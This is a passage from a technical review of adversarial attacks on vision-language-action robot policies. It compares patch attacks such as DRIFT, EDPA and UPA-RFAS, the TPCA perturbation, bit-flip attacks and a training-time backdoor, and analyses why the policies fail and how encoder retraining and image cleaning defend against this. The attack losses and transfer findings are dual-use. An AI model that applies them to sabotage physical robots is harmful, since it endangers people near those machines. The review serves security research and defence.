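| Attack success, random patch | 3.7% (3.6%) | 6.5% (2.7%) |
| Attack success, UADA adapted to flow matching | 13.2% (4.3%) | 30.5% (3.9%) |
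| Attack success, EDPA | 25.3% (5.4%) | 1.5% (2.1%) |
| Attack success, DRIFT | 99.8% (8.5%) | 99.3% (20.0%) |

EDPA's patch measured 64 pixels on both models, because it had no effect on π0 at 32.

DRIFT makes nearly every π0 rollout fail with a small NAD, and the arm's paths suggest why. In five tasks that Tae and Lee plotted, the gripper closed within the first seven movements, while the unattacked model closed it around the 46th, when it had reached the bowl. The arm then moved about the scene with its gripper closed, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. A patch that only reversed the gripper command would produce an NAD of at most one seventh, or 14%, yet the robot could never pick anything up. Small errors in the other movements can also make the robot fail. Guo and colleagues found that noise equal to 2.5% of the movement range cut π0's success rate to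 52.4%, and noise equal to 5% cut it to zero.

In one of the bowl tasks, Tae and Lee also measured how much of π0's attention to the wrist image falls on the area under the patch when the model processes the word "bowl". The share was 1.7% without the patch and 28% to 33% with it. This is consistent with the robot losing track of the bowl, but one task can't show whether the shift in attention causes the failure.

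### One denoising step or several

In their main experiment, Tae and Lee found that attacking several early steps worked less well than attacking one. If an early error affects everything after it, attacking several should work at least as well. They tried to repair the attack on several steps in a supplementary experiment. The table shows the attack success rates on π0.

| Steps included in the loss | Main experiment | Supplement, plain sum | Supplement, conflicts removed |
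|---|---|---|---|
| First only (DRIFT) | 99.8% | | |
| First 3 | 77.5% | 92% | 100% |
| First 5 | 79.7% | 77% | 100% |
| All 10 | | 14.9% | 30.9% |

Their explanation is that the gradients for different steps conflict. A pixel change that raises the velocity error at the first step can lower it at the last. The cosine between the gradients of those two steps is about −0.35, and two gradients of equal length at that angle have a sum 57% as long as their two lengths added together. For all ten steps, the figure is 45%.

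A test of this explanation used PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes another before adding them. The attack on three or five steps then succeeded every time, which is good evidence that conflict between gradients causes much of the drop in success. Conflict doesn't fully explain the results, though. With three steps, 94% of the gradient length remains, but the success rate in the main experiment still drops by 22 points. Gradient length can't matter directly, because the update uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Conflict therefore weakens the patch only when it reverses the direction in which some pixel values change.

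The two experiments also gave different results for the plain sum over three steps (77.5% and 92%), and Tae and Lee don't explain the difference. The three-step results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 28 points on the Goal suite, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

The first step isn't uniquely vulnerable. Attacking any one of the first six steps alone gave a success rate near 100%, while attacking any one of the last four almost never succeeded. The attack targets the first step because that takes the least computation, with one pass through the velocity network per update instead of ten. The evidence that one early step is enough is stronger than the evidence that more steps must weaken the attack, because attacking three or five steps worked just as well once the conflicts were gone.

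The result also differs when an attacker can change the weights. *FlowHijack* (2026) plants a backdoor in a flow-matching model during training, so that a trigger in the scene changes its movements. According to Tae and Lee, that attack needs a wide window of early steps and fails with a narrow one. They think a narrow window gives the network too little to learn a consistent false velocity field from, whereas a patch against fixed weights doesn't require the network to learn anything.

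### Is the robustness "largely illusory"?

Tae and Lee conclude that flow-matching models have appeared robust largely because attacks ignored the denoising steps. Their experiments leave little doubt that π0 and π0.5 are vulnerable, but are less conclusive about why such models had appeared robust. Using the weights, they broke both models in all four suites with one small patch, while random patches of the same size had very little effect. π0's resistance to noise therefore offers no protection against an attacker who has the weights.

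The claim about why earlier attacks did poorly is weaker. The cited robustness benchmark, by Guo and colleagues, contains no optimised images. Its results don't contradict DRIFT's, because π0 can withstand blur and still be vulnerable to a patch optimised against it.

The two baselines also differ from the original attacks. Tae and Lee ran each for 500 updates on the wrist camera, which makes the comparison with DRIFT fair but doesn't show how well the baselines would perform with more updates.

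UADA's results on π0.5 are stronger evidence against the explanation. On the Spatial suite its average over three seeds was 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. A spread that large is possible only if one patch broke close to 90% or more of the tasks and the other two broke few or none. The Object suite shows the same pattern. So a loss on the final movement can produce a patch that breaks π0.5, but it usually doesn't within 500 updates. This version of UADA also takes the denoising steps into account, since its gradient runs through all of them. It may have failed because the optimisation is hard, possibly due to conflicting gradients.

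The patches also don't transfer well. A 64-pixel patch made for π0 had an attack success rate of 8.9% on π0.5, barely above the 6.5% of a random patch. A patch made for π0.5 had a rate of 24.7% on π0. Tae and Lee take this to mean that both models share the weakness but each needs its own patch. Some of the robustness may therefore be real against an attacker who doesn't have the weights.

### Perturbations coupled to the whole path

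Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, published in the journal *Security and Safety*, attacked π0.5 with a bounded perturbation of the camera image. Their attack, TPCA, calculates a new perturbation each time the model plans, which is every five movements, and uses 40 updates for each. Its main loss adds the velocity error at every step to the error in the five movements that the robot is about to carry out:

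$$\mathcal{J} = \sum_{h=1}^{5} \omega_h \big\| a_h^{\text{adv}} - a_h^{\text{clean}} \big\| \;+\; w \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\big\| v_k^{\text{adv}} - v_k^{\text{clean}} \big\|$$

The weights $\omega_h$ add up to 1. The weight $w$ rises from about 0.24 towards 0.6 as the movement error grows, so that the velocity term doesn't use up the small pixel budget before the movements have changed. Another term rewards movement errors above a set threshold. Pan and colleagues ran the model with $K = 5$ steps instead of 10.

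The main comparison uses $w = 0$ with everything else unchanged, so the attack targets only the final movements. The table shows the result on one task from the Spatial suite. "Displacement" is the average distance between the attacked and clean movements.

| Bound | Drop in success, movements only | Drop in success, TPCA | Displacement, movements only | Displacement, TPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
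| 3/255 | 98 points | 98 points | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 2/255 | 87 points | 91 points | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| 1/255 | 17 points | 38 points | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Random noise within the 3/255 bound caused no drop in task success. The velocity term clearly makes the movements deviate more, and did so in 57 of 58 paired comparisons over three tasks. Its effect on task success is less certain, because the 21-point gap between TPCA and the control at 1/255 comes from eight random seeds on one task. Pan and colleagues describe three attempts per seed, but the results for individual seeds are multiples of one fifth, which suggests five. That would make 40 rollouts per attack, with about 15 failures for TPCA and 7 for the control. On the other two tasks, both attacks caused almost no failures at 1/255, and TPCA led by 13 and 4 points at 2/255.

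Pan and colleagues' control attacked the final movements with no velocity term, and already made π0.5 fail almost every time at 3/255. Ignoring the velocities, the reason given in DRIFT, therefore can't fully explain why earlier attacks did poorly on flow-matching models. But Pan and colleagues solve an easier problem, because their perturbation covers the whole image and has to work for only one moment, while a DRIFT patch has to work on images it was never optimised for. Like ADVLA, TPCA needs live access to the robot's camera stream. It also needs time for 40 updates between plans.

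The two papers seem to disagree about how many steps to attack. Attacking more steps weakened DRIFT's patch, but adding velocity errors from all steps to the loss strengthened TPCA. A difference between their losses may explain this. DRIFT's loss includes only velocities, so a patch can score well by changing late velocities that hardly affect the result. TPCA's loss always includes the error in the final movements, and the velocity errors are added to it. TPCA also uses half as many steps, which may leave less room for conflict. Neither team tested the other's design, since Pan and colleagues never attacked the first step alone and Tae and Lee never combined velocities with the final movement. Pan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the π0.5 version they tested and say that their displacement measure doesn't indicate collisions or injuries.

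### Regression heads

OpenVLA-OFT calculates its actions in a single pass, without noise or denoising steps. An attacker can use the distance between the clean and altered actions as the loss, and the gradient passes directly back through the head and the backbone.

Trinh and colleagues tried two standard attacks on OpenVLA-OFT and compared that model with DeepThinkVLA, which writes out its reasoning and then outputs action tokens with 2,048 bins per dimension. The one-step attack changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, in the direction given by a single gradient. The ten-step attack is projected gradient descent. The table shows success rates over the four LIBERO suites, with 600 rollouts for each rate.

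| Model | Action head | No attack | One step, 8/255 | Ten steps, 4/255 | Ten steps, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | regression | 96.5% | 83.5% | 35.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | tokens | 93.0% | 55.8% | 75.5% | 49.8% |

Of the two models, the regression model is more robust to the one-step attack but less robust to the ten-step attack. Trinh and colleagues think that the regression head's loss curves sharply, so a single gradient is a poor guide to a large step. They tested for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are of little use to an attacker even though the model isn't robust, and found no sign of it. The ten-step attack was also stronger against the original OpenVLA, which doesn't use a regression head, by an average of 17 points in another simulator.

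This is the clearest case in which a model with action tokens withstood an optimised image better than one without, but the action head may not be the reason. The models also differ in size, backbone and training, and the attack on DeepThinkVLA may have been weaker than it could be. In the one-step version, Trinh and colleagues held the model's written reasoning fixed while they calculated the perturbation, then let the model write new reasoning from the altered image. If they did the same with ten steps, they optimised the perturbation for reasoning that the model no longer used.

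A gradient-free search that tried 100 altered images barely affected OpenVLA-OFT, leaving it at 95.5% success. That is few tries for an image with 150,528 pixel values. The result shows that gradients save an attacker a great deal of work, but not that a gradient-free search with more tries would fail.

A brief attack on a regression head can also do lasting damage. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, put EDPA patches in both camera views of OpenVLA-OFT, removed them after a few action chunks, and let the model continue from wherever the arm had ended up. On the Long suite, the model could still finish the task in 77.9% of episodes when they removed the patches as soon as the movements were clearly affected. When they removed them five chunks (two seconds) later, it could finish only 36.2%.

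With random errors of the same size as those the patch caused, the model still finished 89.9% of episodes after five chunks, and 87.0% when the errors kept the same direction throughout. With a random patch, it finished 95.7%. The size of the error therefore explains little of the damage, and the patch must push the arm or the objects into positions that are unusually hard to recover from. A similar lasting effect appeared in the original OpenVLA, so neither regression nor action chunks are necessary for it.

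### Altered weights and world-action models

An attacker can also use the gradient to choose which of the model's weights to corrupt. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies this for token, regression and flow-matching heads, assuming the attacker can flip individual bits in the computer's memory. On OpenVLA-OFT, three flips chosen with the gradient changed the output by about as much as the model's normal movements, while 300 flips chosen naively barely changed it. Unlike a sticker, this attack requires access to the memory of the robot's computer. The result shows that an average over random faults can hide a few very harmful ones.

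Some newer open models predict future video along with the movements. *BadWAM* (2026) attacks these world-action models mainly by querying them, and includes a gradient attack as a reference for how much stronger an attack could be. At the start of an episode, the attacker optimises one bounded perturbation to push the action chunk as far as possible from the clean one, the same kind of loss as in the movements-only attack on π0.5. The gradient attack was stronger than the query attack, and random perturbations of the same size were much weaker than either.

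## Competing explanations of why the models fail

With a patch of random noise on the table, OpenVLA still completes most LIBERO tasks. With an optimised patch of the same size, it completes almost none. Researchers have offered four explanations for the difference:

- The vision encoder has overfitted to the look of robot arms, and a patch that resembles an arm misleads it.
- The weakness comes from the vision-language model that developers turned into the VLA.
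- Robot policies trained on similar data end up with similar weaknesses, whatever model they started from.
- Small errors add up over a rollout, so it matters little where they come from.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Error accumulation, for example, would explain how a wrong movement leads to a failed task, but not why a patch causes the wrong movement.

### Has the encoder overfitted to robot arms?

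The main evidence for overfitting is the patches' appearance. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their optimised patches resemble the joints of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues saw arm-like structures in every patch they display, including EDPA patches for three models and UADA and UPA patches for OpenVLA. The EDPA patches for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT look more like an arm than those for π0. None of these losses rewards resemblance to anything, so the arm-like shapes probably emerged because they disturb the models more than other shapes do.

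*VLA-Hijack* also shows patches with metallic joints and grippers, computed on several models using simulated and real recordings. These patches are weaker evidence because the attack was designed to make the model perceive a second robot.

The two teams explain the resemblance differently. Wang and colleagues suspect that a VLA becomes biased towards a robot's most prominent features because developers often train it on that robot alone, with restricted camera views. Xu and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the vision encoder. They argue that robot datasets are tiny compared with the internet-scale collections used for ordinary vision models, and that most of their pictures come from a third-person camera, so the arm appears in every picture and fills much of it.

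These hypotheses suggest different remedies. If the cause is a lack of variety, adding other arms to the training data should help even if no camera is mounted on the robot. If the cause is that an arm dominates every picture, other arms would help less, while a larger dataset or pictures from a wrist camera should help even with a single robot. Neither team retrained a model to test these predictions.

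The single-robot hypothesis fits the LIBERO copies of OpenVLA better than the original model. The copies were fine-tuned on one simulated arm, while the original was trained on about 970,000 recordings of many kinds of robot. Wang and colleagues made some of their patches using the original model and recordings of one arm, the WidowX. These patches also worked on the LIBERO copies, which control a different arm, a simulated Franka Panda. This suggests that the models respond to arms in general, or to patterns unrelated to arms, more than to a memorised picture of one robot.

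The second piece of evidence comes from attention maps. Xu and colleagues put a patch in the top-left corner of OpenVLA's input image and plotted the attention from the instruction's words to each part of the image. Without a patch, the attention was on the arm and the important objects, and a patch of random noise hardly changed this. With an EDPA patch, most of the attention in the language model's first layer moved to the corner, and the same shift appeared in the last layer.

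A shift in attention fits the overfitting hypothesis, but also almost any other explanation in which the patch produces unusual image vectors. The plots also don't show that the shift causes the failure. A researcher could test that by forcing the attention back to the objects and seeing whether the robot recovers.

A more basic objection is that strong sensitivity to arms needn't be overfitting. OpenVLA receives one image and no joint readings, so it can locate its gripper only by finding it in the image. The right movement towards a bowl depends on the gripper's position, so a model that has learned the task well must react strongly to things that look like an arm, and a convincing fake should mislead it. *VLA-Hijack* attributes the failures to this reliance on seeing the robot's own body. The "phantom robot" that *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via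 Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* identifies in the encoder's features fits this explanation as well as it fits overfitting.

π0's patches don't settle the matter either. π0 gets its joint angles from sensors, so it has less need to find the arm in the picture. It also saw more varied camera views in training. Either fact could explain why its patches look less like an arm. In addition, Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, and people easily see familiar shapes in noisy patterns.

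### Do extra cameras help?

Xu and colleagues also support their hypothesis by comparing models. Under EDPA, OpenVLA failed most often, followed by OpenVLA-OFT and then π0. OpenVLA learned mainly from an external camera. OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA's trained encoder and adds a wrist camera only during fine-tuning. π0 had wrist images from the start of its robot training. Xu and colleagues argue that the earlier a model sees other viewpoints, the less its encoder overfits to the arm's appearance. They also suggest that several viewpoints help by giving the model more information about the scene.

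Random patches also harm the models to different degrees, but the order of vulnerability is the same after allowing for this. Relative to each model's success rate with random noise, EDPA reduced success by 100% for OpenVLA, about 59% for OpenVLA-OFT and about 33% for π0.

But the models differ in more than their camera settings, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. OpenVLA-OFT also has a different action head and can read the state of the arm, and π0 differs in its encoder, language model and training data as well. Any of these differences could produce the same order.

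A second view may supply useful information, but Xu and colleagues' experiment can't show how much a clean view would help, because they put a separate patch in each camera's picture.

The DRIFT attack of Tae and Lee comes closer to such a test. Their patch altered only the wrist camera's image, and π0 and π0.5 still failed in nearly every rollout. At least for these two models, an unaltered image from the outside camera didn't protect against an attacker who had the weights. This result is also some evidence against the idea that the weakness comes from arms in third-person images, because a wrist camera mostly shows the gripper and what lies under it.

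A second camera might still help against weaker attacks. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of OpenVLA-OFT that differ only in whether they use the wrist camera, then attack both in the same way.

### Weaknesses from the vision-language model

Pang and colleagues use "ancestor" to mean the vision-language model that developers fine-tuned to make a VLA. They expect the VLA to keep most of the ancestor's ability to recognise a scene and find what an instruction refers to, because the robot data used for fine-tuning are much smaller and narrower than the data the ancestor learned from. If so, a patch that disrupts these abilities in the ancestor should also disrupt the VLA.

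They tested this in October 2026 with patches optimised only on Prismatic-7B, the ancestor of both OpenVLA and another VLA called UniVLA. The patches covered 5% of the picture, at a random place in each rollout. One part of the loss changes the image vectors that the projector passes to the language model, much as EDPA does. The other part works deeper inside the language model:

1. For each training picture, the attacker collects words for the target object, its attributes and its position, such as "bowl", "black" and "beside the plate".
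2. The attacker takes the vectors for the image squares from a middle layer of the language model and multiplies them by the model's output matrix. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which words each vector is closest to.
3. The loss lowers the scores of the collected words, mostly at the squares where they were highest in the clean picture.

Prismatic processes the image before the text, so the image vectors can't depend on the instruction. The instruction only determines which words the attacker tries to erase. The order of optimisation also matters. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA's success rate was 39.0% when the word loss started only after the patch had disrupted the image vectors, and 47.0% when both losses were used from the start.

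The table gives success rates over 500 rollouts per suite. The grey patch, a plain square of the same size, shows the effect of simply covering part of the picture.

| Model | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 79.4% | 68.8% | 77.4% | 49.4% | 68.8% |
| | Random noise | 66.2% | 48.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 49.0% |
| | Grey | 62.0% | 49.4% | 57.6% | 23.6% | 48.2% |
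| | Optimised on Prismatic | 39.0% | 34.2% | 46.4% | 13.2% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | None | 88.8% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| | Random noise | 71.6% | 64.0% | 80.4% | 54.2% | 67.6% |
| | Grey | 77.6% | 75.6% | 84.2% | 60.0% | 74.4% |
| | Optimised on Prismatic | 42.0% | 50.2% | 68.0% | 23.6% | 46.0% |

An attacker with no access to UniVLA could thus halve its success rate. But random noise accounts for about 26 points of the 47-point drop, and the optimised pattern for about 22. On OpenVLA, the pattern accounts for 16 points of a 36-point drop.

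The data don't support Pang and colleagues' conclusion that the attack is strongest on tasks that need precise localisation. They base this conclusion on OpenVLA, where the gap between the optimised and the random patch is largest on Spatial (27 points) and smallest on Long (8 points). But OpenVLA completes so few Long tasks with a random patch that the gap there couldn't be much larger. The optimised patch removed 41% of the successes seen with a random patch on Spatial and 39% on Long. On UniVLA, the gap is slightly larger on Long than on Spatial even in points.

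The best evidence for inheritance is a control in which Pang and colleagues optimised the patches on models other than OpenVLA's ancestor, Prismatic. With patches from PaliGemma, OpenVLA succeeded in 48.7% of rollouts, about the same as with random noise. Patches from LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's Llama 2 language model but has a different vision encoder, lowered success to 43.8%, compared with 33.2% for patches from Prismatic. This means that the patch has to come from a closely related model, and most of the effect seems to require a shared vision encoder.

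Patches also work less well when they are made on a model further back in the attacked model's training history. EDPA patches made on the LIBERO version of OpenVLA raised the failure rate by 53 percentage points more than random noise did. Those made on the original OpenVLA raised it by 28 points more, and the Prismatic patches by 16 points more. The comparison is rough because the methods and patch positions differ, but it suggests that each round of training changes which patterns work. It doesn't show that training creates the weakness, because a VLA and the model it was trained from may both be vulnerable, each to different patches.

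π0.5 is a clear exception. Its ancestor is PaliGemma, and patches optimised on PaliGemma left it at 93.6% success, against 94.6% with random noise. Pang and colleagues give two reasons. Training changed so much of PaliGemma that its internal representations no longer match those of π0.5, and the flow-matching head smooths out disturbances over its many steps. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Tae and Lee's patches, which passed through the same kind of head and made π0.5 fail almost every time. A change in the representations is more plausible, but Pang and colleagues infer it from the training procedure without measuring it.

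Inheritance from a vision-language model also can't be the only source of the weakness. Optimised images can fool many kinds of neural networks, including plain image classifiers, so a robot model not built on a vision-language model would probably be vulnerable too.

### Weaknesses shared by policies trained on similar data

One of Pang and colleagues' comparisons suggests a different source. They also tested UADA patches made on OpenVLA, which is not an ancestor of π0.5. π0.5 succeeded in 87.7% of rollouts with patches optimised on LIBERO recordings and in 82.9% with patches optimised on BridgeData recordings. Patches from an unrelated robot model reduced π0.5's success more than those from its own ancestor. UADA also uses a different loss, which may explain some of the gap, but the result would make sense if robot training gave both models a common weakness.

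Lu and colleagues based a transferable attack on this idea. They computed two VLAs' features for the same images and fitted a linear formula that predicts one model's features from the other's. The formula explained about 65% of the variation, and the strongest shared patterns were almost perfectly correlated. They conclude that the models share part of their feature space, and that a patch changing one model's features there should change the other's too.

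They also derive a guarantee. Let $\Delta \mathbf{z}$ be the change that a patch causes in the features of the model the attacker has, and $\Delta \mathbf{g}$ the change in the victim's features. If the victim's features are a linear map $A$ of the attacker's plus a remainder, then

$$\|\Delta \mathbf{g}\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta \mathbf{z}\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the remainder can change. If the factor is 0.5, the attacker's features change by 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, the victim's features must change by at least 3. If the factor is 0.1, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing because a length can't be negative.

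The guarantee is probably vacuous for real models. VLA features have thousands of components, and Lu and colleagues report that the models share only a low-dimensional part of that space. In the remaining directions, $A$ may shrink a vector to almost nothing. The linear formula also leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, so $\varepsilon$ may be large. Because the bound covers the worst case, patches may still transfer in practice, but experiments would have to show that.

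Their method, called UPA-RFAS, is unrelated to the UPA loss despite the name. It has three main parts:

- The basic loss pushes the features of the patched picture away from those of the clean one.
- While the attacker optimises the patch, a second optimisation adds faint pixel changes that counteract it. The patch therefore has to work against a slightly hardened model, which should favour patterns that don't depend on quirks of one network.
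- Two further losses draw the words' attention to the patch and make the patch's features match unrelated phrases instead of the instruction.

Other teams have since adapted UPA-RFAS, with more modest results than Lu and colleagues reported for OpenVLA-OFT. Pang and colleagues could use only its feature losses on Prismatic, and they got OpenVLA down to 41.5%, compared with 49.0% for random noise.

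The broadest test of transfer so far is *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026). Liu, Lin and colleagues optimised patches on FastWAM, a world-action model, and tried them unchanged on two other world-action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. The patch is a 25-centimetre square that lies under an object the robot has to move. The simulator renders it in both camera views, so it changes angle as the wrist moves and disappears behind objects in front of it. The loss compares the internal vectors from which FastWAM computes its movements, with and without the patch.

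The table gives success rates over 400 rollouts. All the patches were the same size and were placed in the same positions. Liu and colleagues made two versions of their patch using different distance measures, and the table shows the one based on cosine distance.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for optimisation) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
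| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.0% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 49.0% | 26.0% |

The patch damaged models the attacker had never used about as much as it damaged FastWAM. A shared vision-language base model can't explain this, because Cosmos Policy is a fine-tuned video model. The flow-matching head in π0 doesn't seem to reduce the effect of a transferred patch either, since π0 had the lowest success rate of all the models under attack.

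Liu and colleagues also found that π0 had a lower success rate than OpenVLA-OFT with all six optimised patches they tried, the reverse of the order Xu and colleagues found. The patches come from FastWAM, which may resemble π0 more than it resembles OpenVLA-OFT, but the reversal still makes it harder to argue that π0's early wrist pictures make it robust to patches in general.

The experiment doesn't show that similar training data cause the shared weakness, because it included no model trained on other data for comparison. All five models complete more than 90% of LIBERO tasks without a patch, so their developers must have trained them on that benchmark. The models also share the scenes, the cameras and the simulated arm, and a loud pattern under a bowl may make the bowl harder for any vision system to recognise. Even the random patch lowered the models' success rates by 7 to 33 points.

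The closest available comparison is Wang and colleagues' test on LLaRA, where OpenVLA's patches had only a weak effect. This would be expected if shared data mattered, but LLaRA's different design could also explain it.

Other results suggest that the images used to optimise a patch matter less than the model. Pang and colleagues' patches worked about equally well on OpenVLA when optimised with LIBERO or BridgeData images (33.2% and 32.9% success). Xu and colleagues made EDPA patches on the Spatial suite and tested them on the other three. OpenVLA failed every time. π0 failed in 48.3% of rollouts, close to the 51.5% for patches made for those suites. OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate fell further, from 73.2% with patches made for those suites to 55.1%.

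The patches did much less damage when Liu and colleagues moved them from under the object to three fixed spots on the table. Even at the most damaging of these spots, task success was 24.5 to 44.5 points higher than with the patch under the object, depending on the model. If the patch worked mainly by being mistaken for a second arm, it shouldn't need to lie under the bowl. However, the optimisation only placed it under objects, so the pattern may be specialised for that position.

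### Small errors that accumulate

Wang and colleagues write that errors in one dimension tend to propagate and grow during a task, and they support this with plots of the arm's path. If accumulation fully explained the failures, any disturbance of the same size would do the same damage, regardless of its origin.

A measurement by Pang and colleagues fits this idea. They compared the movements OpenVLA produced for single frames with and without a patch, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.48 with their patch and 0.52 with random noise, which means their patch caused an average error only about 12% larger than noise did. Yet on full Spatial rollouts, success was 39.0% with their patch and 66.2% with noise. Small differences per frame may have grown over the rollout. The optimised patch could also have done far more damage in a few frames, such as during the grasp, that the average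 hides.

Wu and colleagues tested this idea more directly by removing EDPA patches partway through rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT. To compare the patch with other disturbances, they had to restart the simulator from exactly the same state, but they found that LIBERO's standard snapshots leave out some of it, such as the gripper's internal command. That omission alone could change the next movement by 0.148 on a scale from −1 to +1, about 19 of OpenVLA's bins. They also saved the missing data and checked that a restarted rollout repeated the original exactly.

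To produce random errors of the same size as the patch's, they measured the average error $\rho$ that the patch caused at each action chunk, drew a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and added

$$\boldsymbol{\eta} = \rho\,\frac{\mathbf{u}}{m(\mathbf{u})}, \qquad m(\mathbf{u}) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|u_i|$$

to the movements the model chose from clean pictures, where $D$ is the number of values. In another control, the direction stayed the same for the whole episode, so the errors couldn't cancel out. The table gives the share of Long episodes that the model could still finish after the disturbance ended. Each row covers 69 to 77 episodes.

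| Disturbance ends | EDPA patch | Random errors, same size | Same size, fixed direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it first clearly changes the movements | 77.9% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk later | 70.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 2 chunks later | 64.9% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks later | 36.2% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

The damage from the patch grows with time, as expected if errors accumulate. After five chunks, the patch has lowered the model's performance by 64 points, but random errors of the same size account for only 10 to 13 of those points, so the source of the errors also matters.

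The controls match the average size of the error but not how it is spread over the dimensions. If the patch changes only the gripper command, by 1.4, the average error over the seven dimensions of one movement is 0.2. A random error of the same average size changes every dimension by roughly 0.2, which usually isn't enough to turn "open" into "close". Tae and Lee saw their patch close π0's gripper long before it reached the bowl, so such concentrated errors are plausible. Wu and colleagues also cut the disturbed movements back to the allowed range, which may have made some of the random errors smaller than intended. Part of the gap may therefore come from which dimension the error affects rather than from any special property of the positions the patch leads to.

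Random errors can also ruin a task if they last long enough, as Guo and colleagues found when they added noise to π0's movements for whole rollouts.

Accumulating errors also don't explain when the failures happen in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In six tasks that involve moving two objects, they kept the patch under the second object from the start. The five models completed the whole task in 10 of 300 rollouts with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with the other, but the robot handled the first object correctly in 87% and 90% of the failed rollouts, respectively. If the patch had caused errors that built up steadily from the first picture, the robot should have had trouble with the first object too. Instead, it seems to fail mostly when it turns to the object on top of the patch. Liu and colleagues report no random patch for this test, but other optimised patches in the same position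 left up to 47% of rollouts successful, so the presence of a patch can't explain all of the failures.

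## Defences and what they show about the fault

A defence that changes one part of a model tests whether the fault lies in that part. If retraining the vision encoder restored the robot's success, for example, the language model and the action head would probably be sound. Anyone who wants to use the defence also needs to know how much it lowers success when nobody attacks, and whether it withstands an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and optimises the patch to get around it.

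### Cleaning the picture

The simplest defence processes each camera image before the model receives it. Wang and colleagues tried four methods against their patches on OpenVLA:

- JPEG compression, at quality settings from 50 down to 10
- median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of a square of neighbours 3 to 9 pixels wide
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.1
- fewer colours, from the usual 256 shades per channel down to between 64 and 8

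Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack still works against most of these defences. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues found the same for patches made from the first frames of a rollout. On average, 81.0% of rollouts failed with uncleaned images, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with blur.

Patches probably don't work through fine pixel detail. They can contain large, high-contrast shapes that survive a blur, and the random tilts and rotations used by Wang and colleagues favour patterns that don't depend on exact pixel values.

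Cleaning might work better against bounded perturbations, which neither team tested. With 8 shades per channel, neighbouring shades are about 36 levels apart, so a change of 4 levels moves a pixel value to another shade in only about one case in nine. An adaptive attacker could concentrate on the values close to a boundary between shades.

### Retraining only the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues tried to repair OpenVLA by retraining its vision encoder and leaving the rest of the model alone. If $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the original encoder, $\mathcal{E}$ the retrained one, $x$ a clean picture and $x'$ the same picture with a patch, they minimise

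$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha_2\,\big\|\mathcal{E}(x)-\mathcal{E}_0(x)\big\|_2^2 + (1-\alpha_2)\,\big\|\mathcal{E}(x')-\mathcal{E}_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

with $\alpha_2 = 0.5$. The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean pictures the same as before. The second makes a patched picture produce the embeddings of the clean one. Both terms use the original encoder's output as the target, so the language model keeps receiving the kind of embeddings it learned to read.

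Xu and colleagues generated the patches for this training with EDPA, their own attack on the embeddings. They used every intermediate patch from the optimisation and restarted it from random noise every 1,000 updates, so that the encoder wouldn't learn to ignore just one pattern. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates before and after retraining.

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
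|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% → 17.9% | 12.0% → 17.3% | 26.9% → 22.8% | 48.1% → 49.0% | 25.3% → 26.8% |
| Random noise | 34.8% → 19.4% | 39.2% → 16.0% | 37.9% → 23.0% | 74.9% → 50.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% → 39.4% | 100% → 58.6% | 100% → 73.9% | 100% → 91.2% | 100% → 65.8% |
| UADA | 98.9% → 65.4% | 92.5% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.6% | 99.6% → 97.4% | 97.4% → 78.3% |
| UPA | 99.1% → 46.6% | 92.1% → 43.9% | 98.9% → 68.3% | 99.6% → 86.7% | 97.4% → 61.4% |

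The retrained encoder almost cancels the effect of random noise, but optimised patches still do a lot of damage, most of all on Long. There, the model with the retrained encoder completes 51.0% of rollouts without a patch, 8.8% with an EDPA patch and 2.6% with a UADA patch. On Spatial, the EDPA patch reduces successes by only about a quarter.

Longer tasks give the errors that remain after retraining more chances to cause failure, which could explain much of why the retrained model does worse on Long. Under EDPA, it keeps 74% of its successes on Spatial and 50% on Object. If a Long task consisted of two such stages, the model should keep between 25% and 55%. It keeps 17%, so Long tasks are probably harder to protect for other reasons too.

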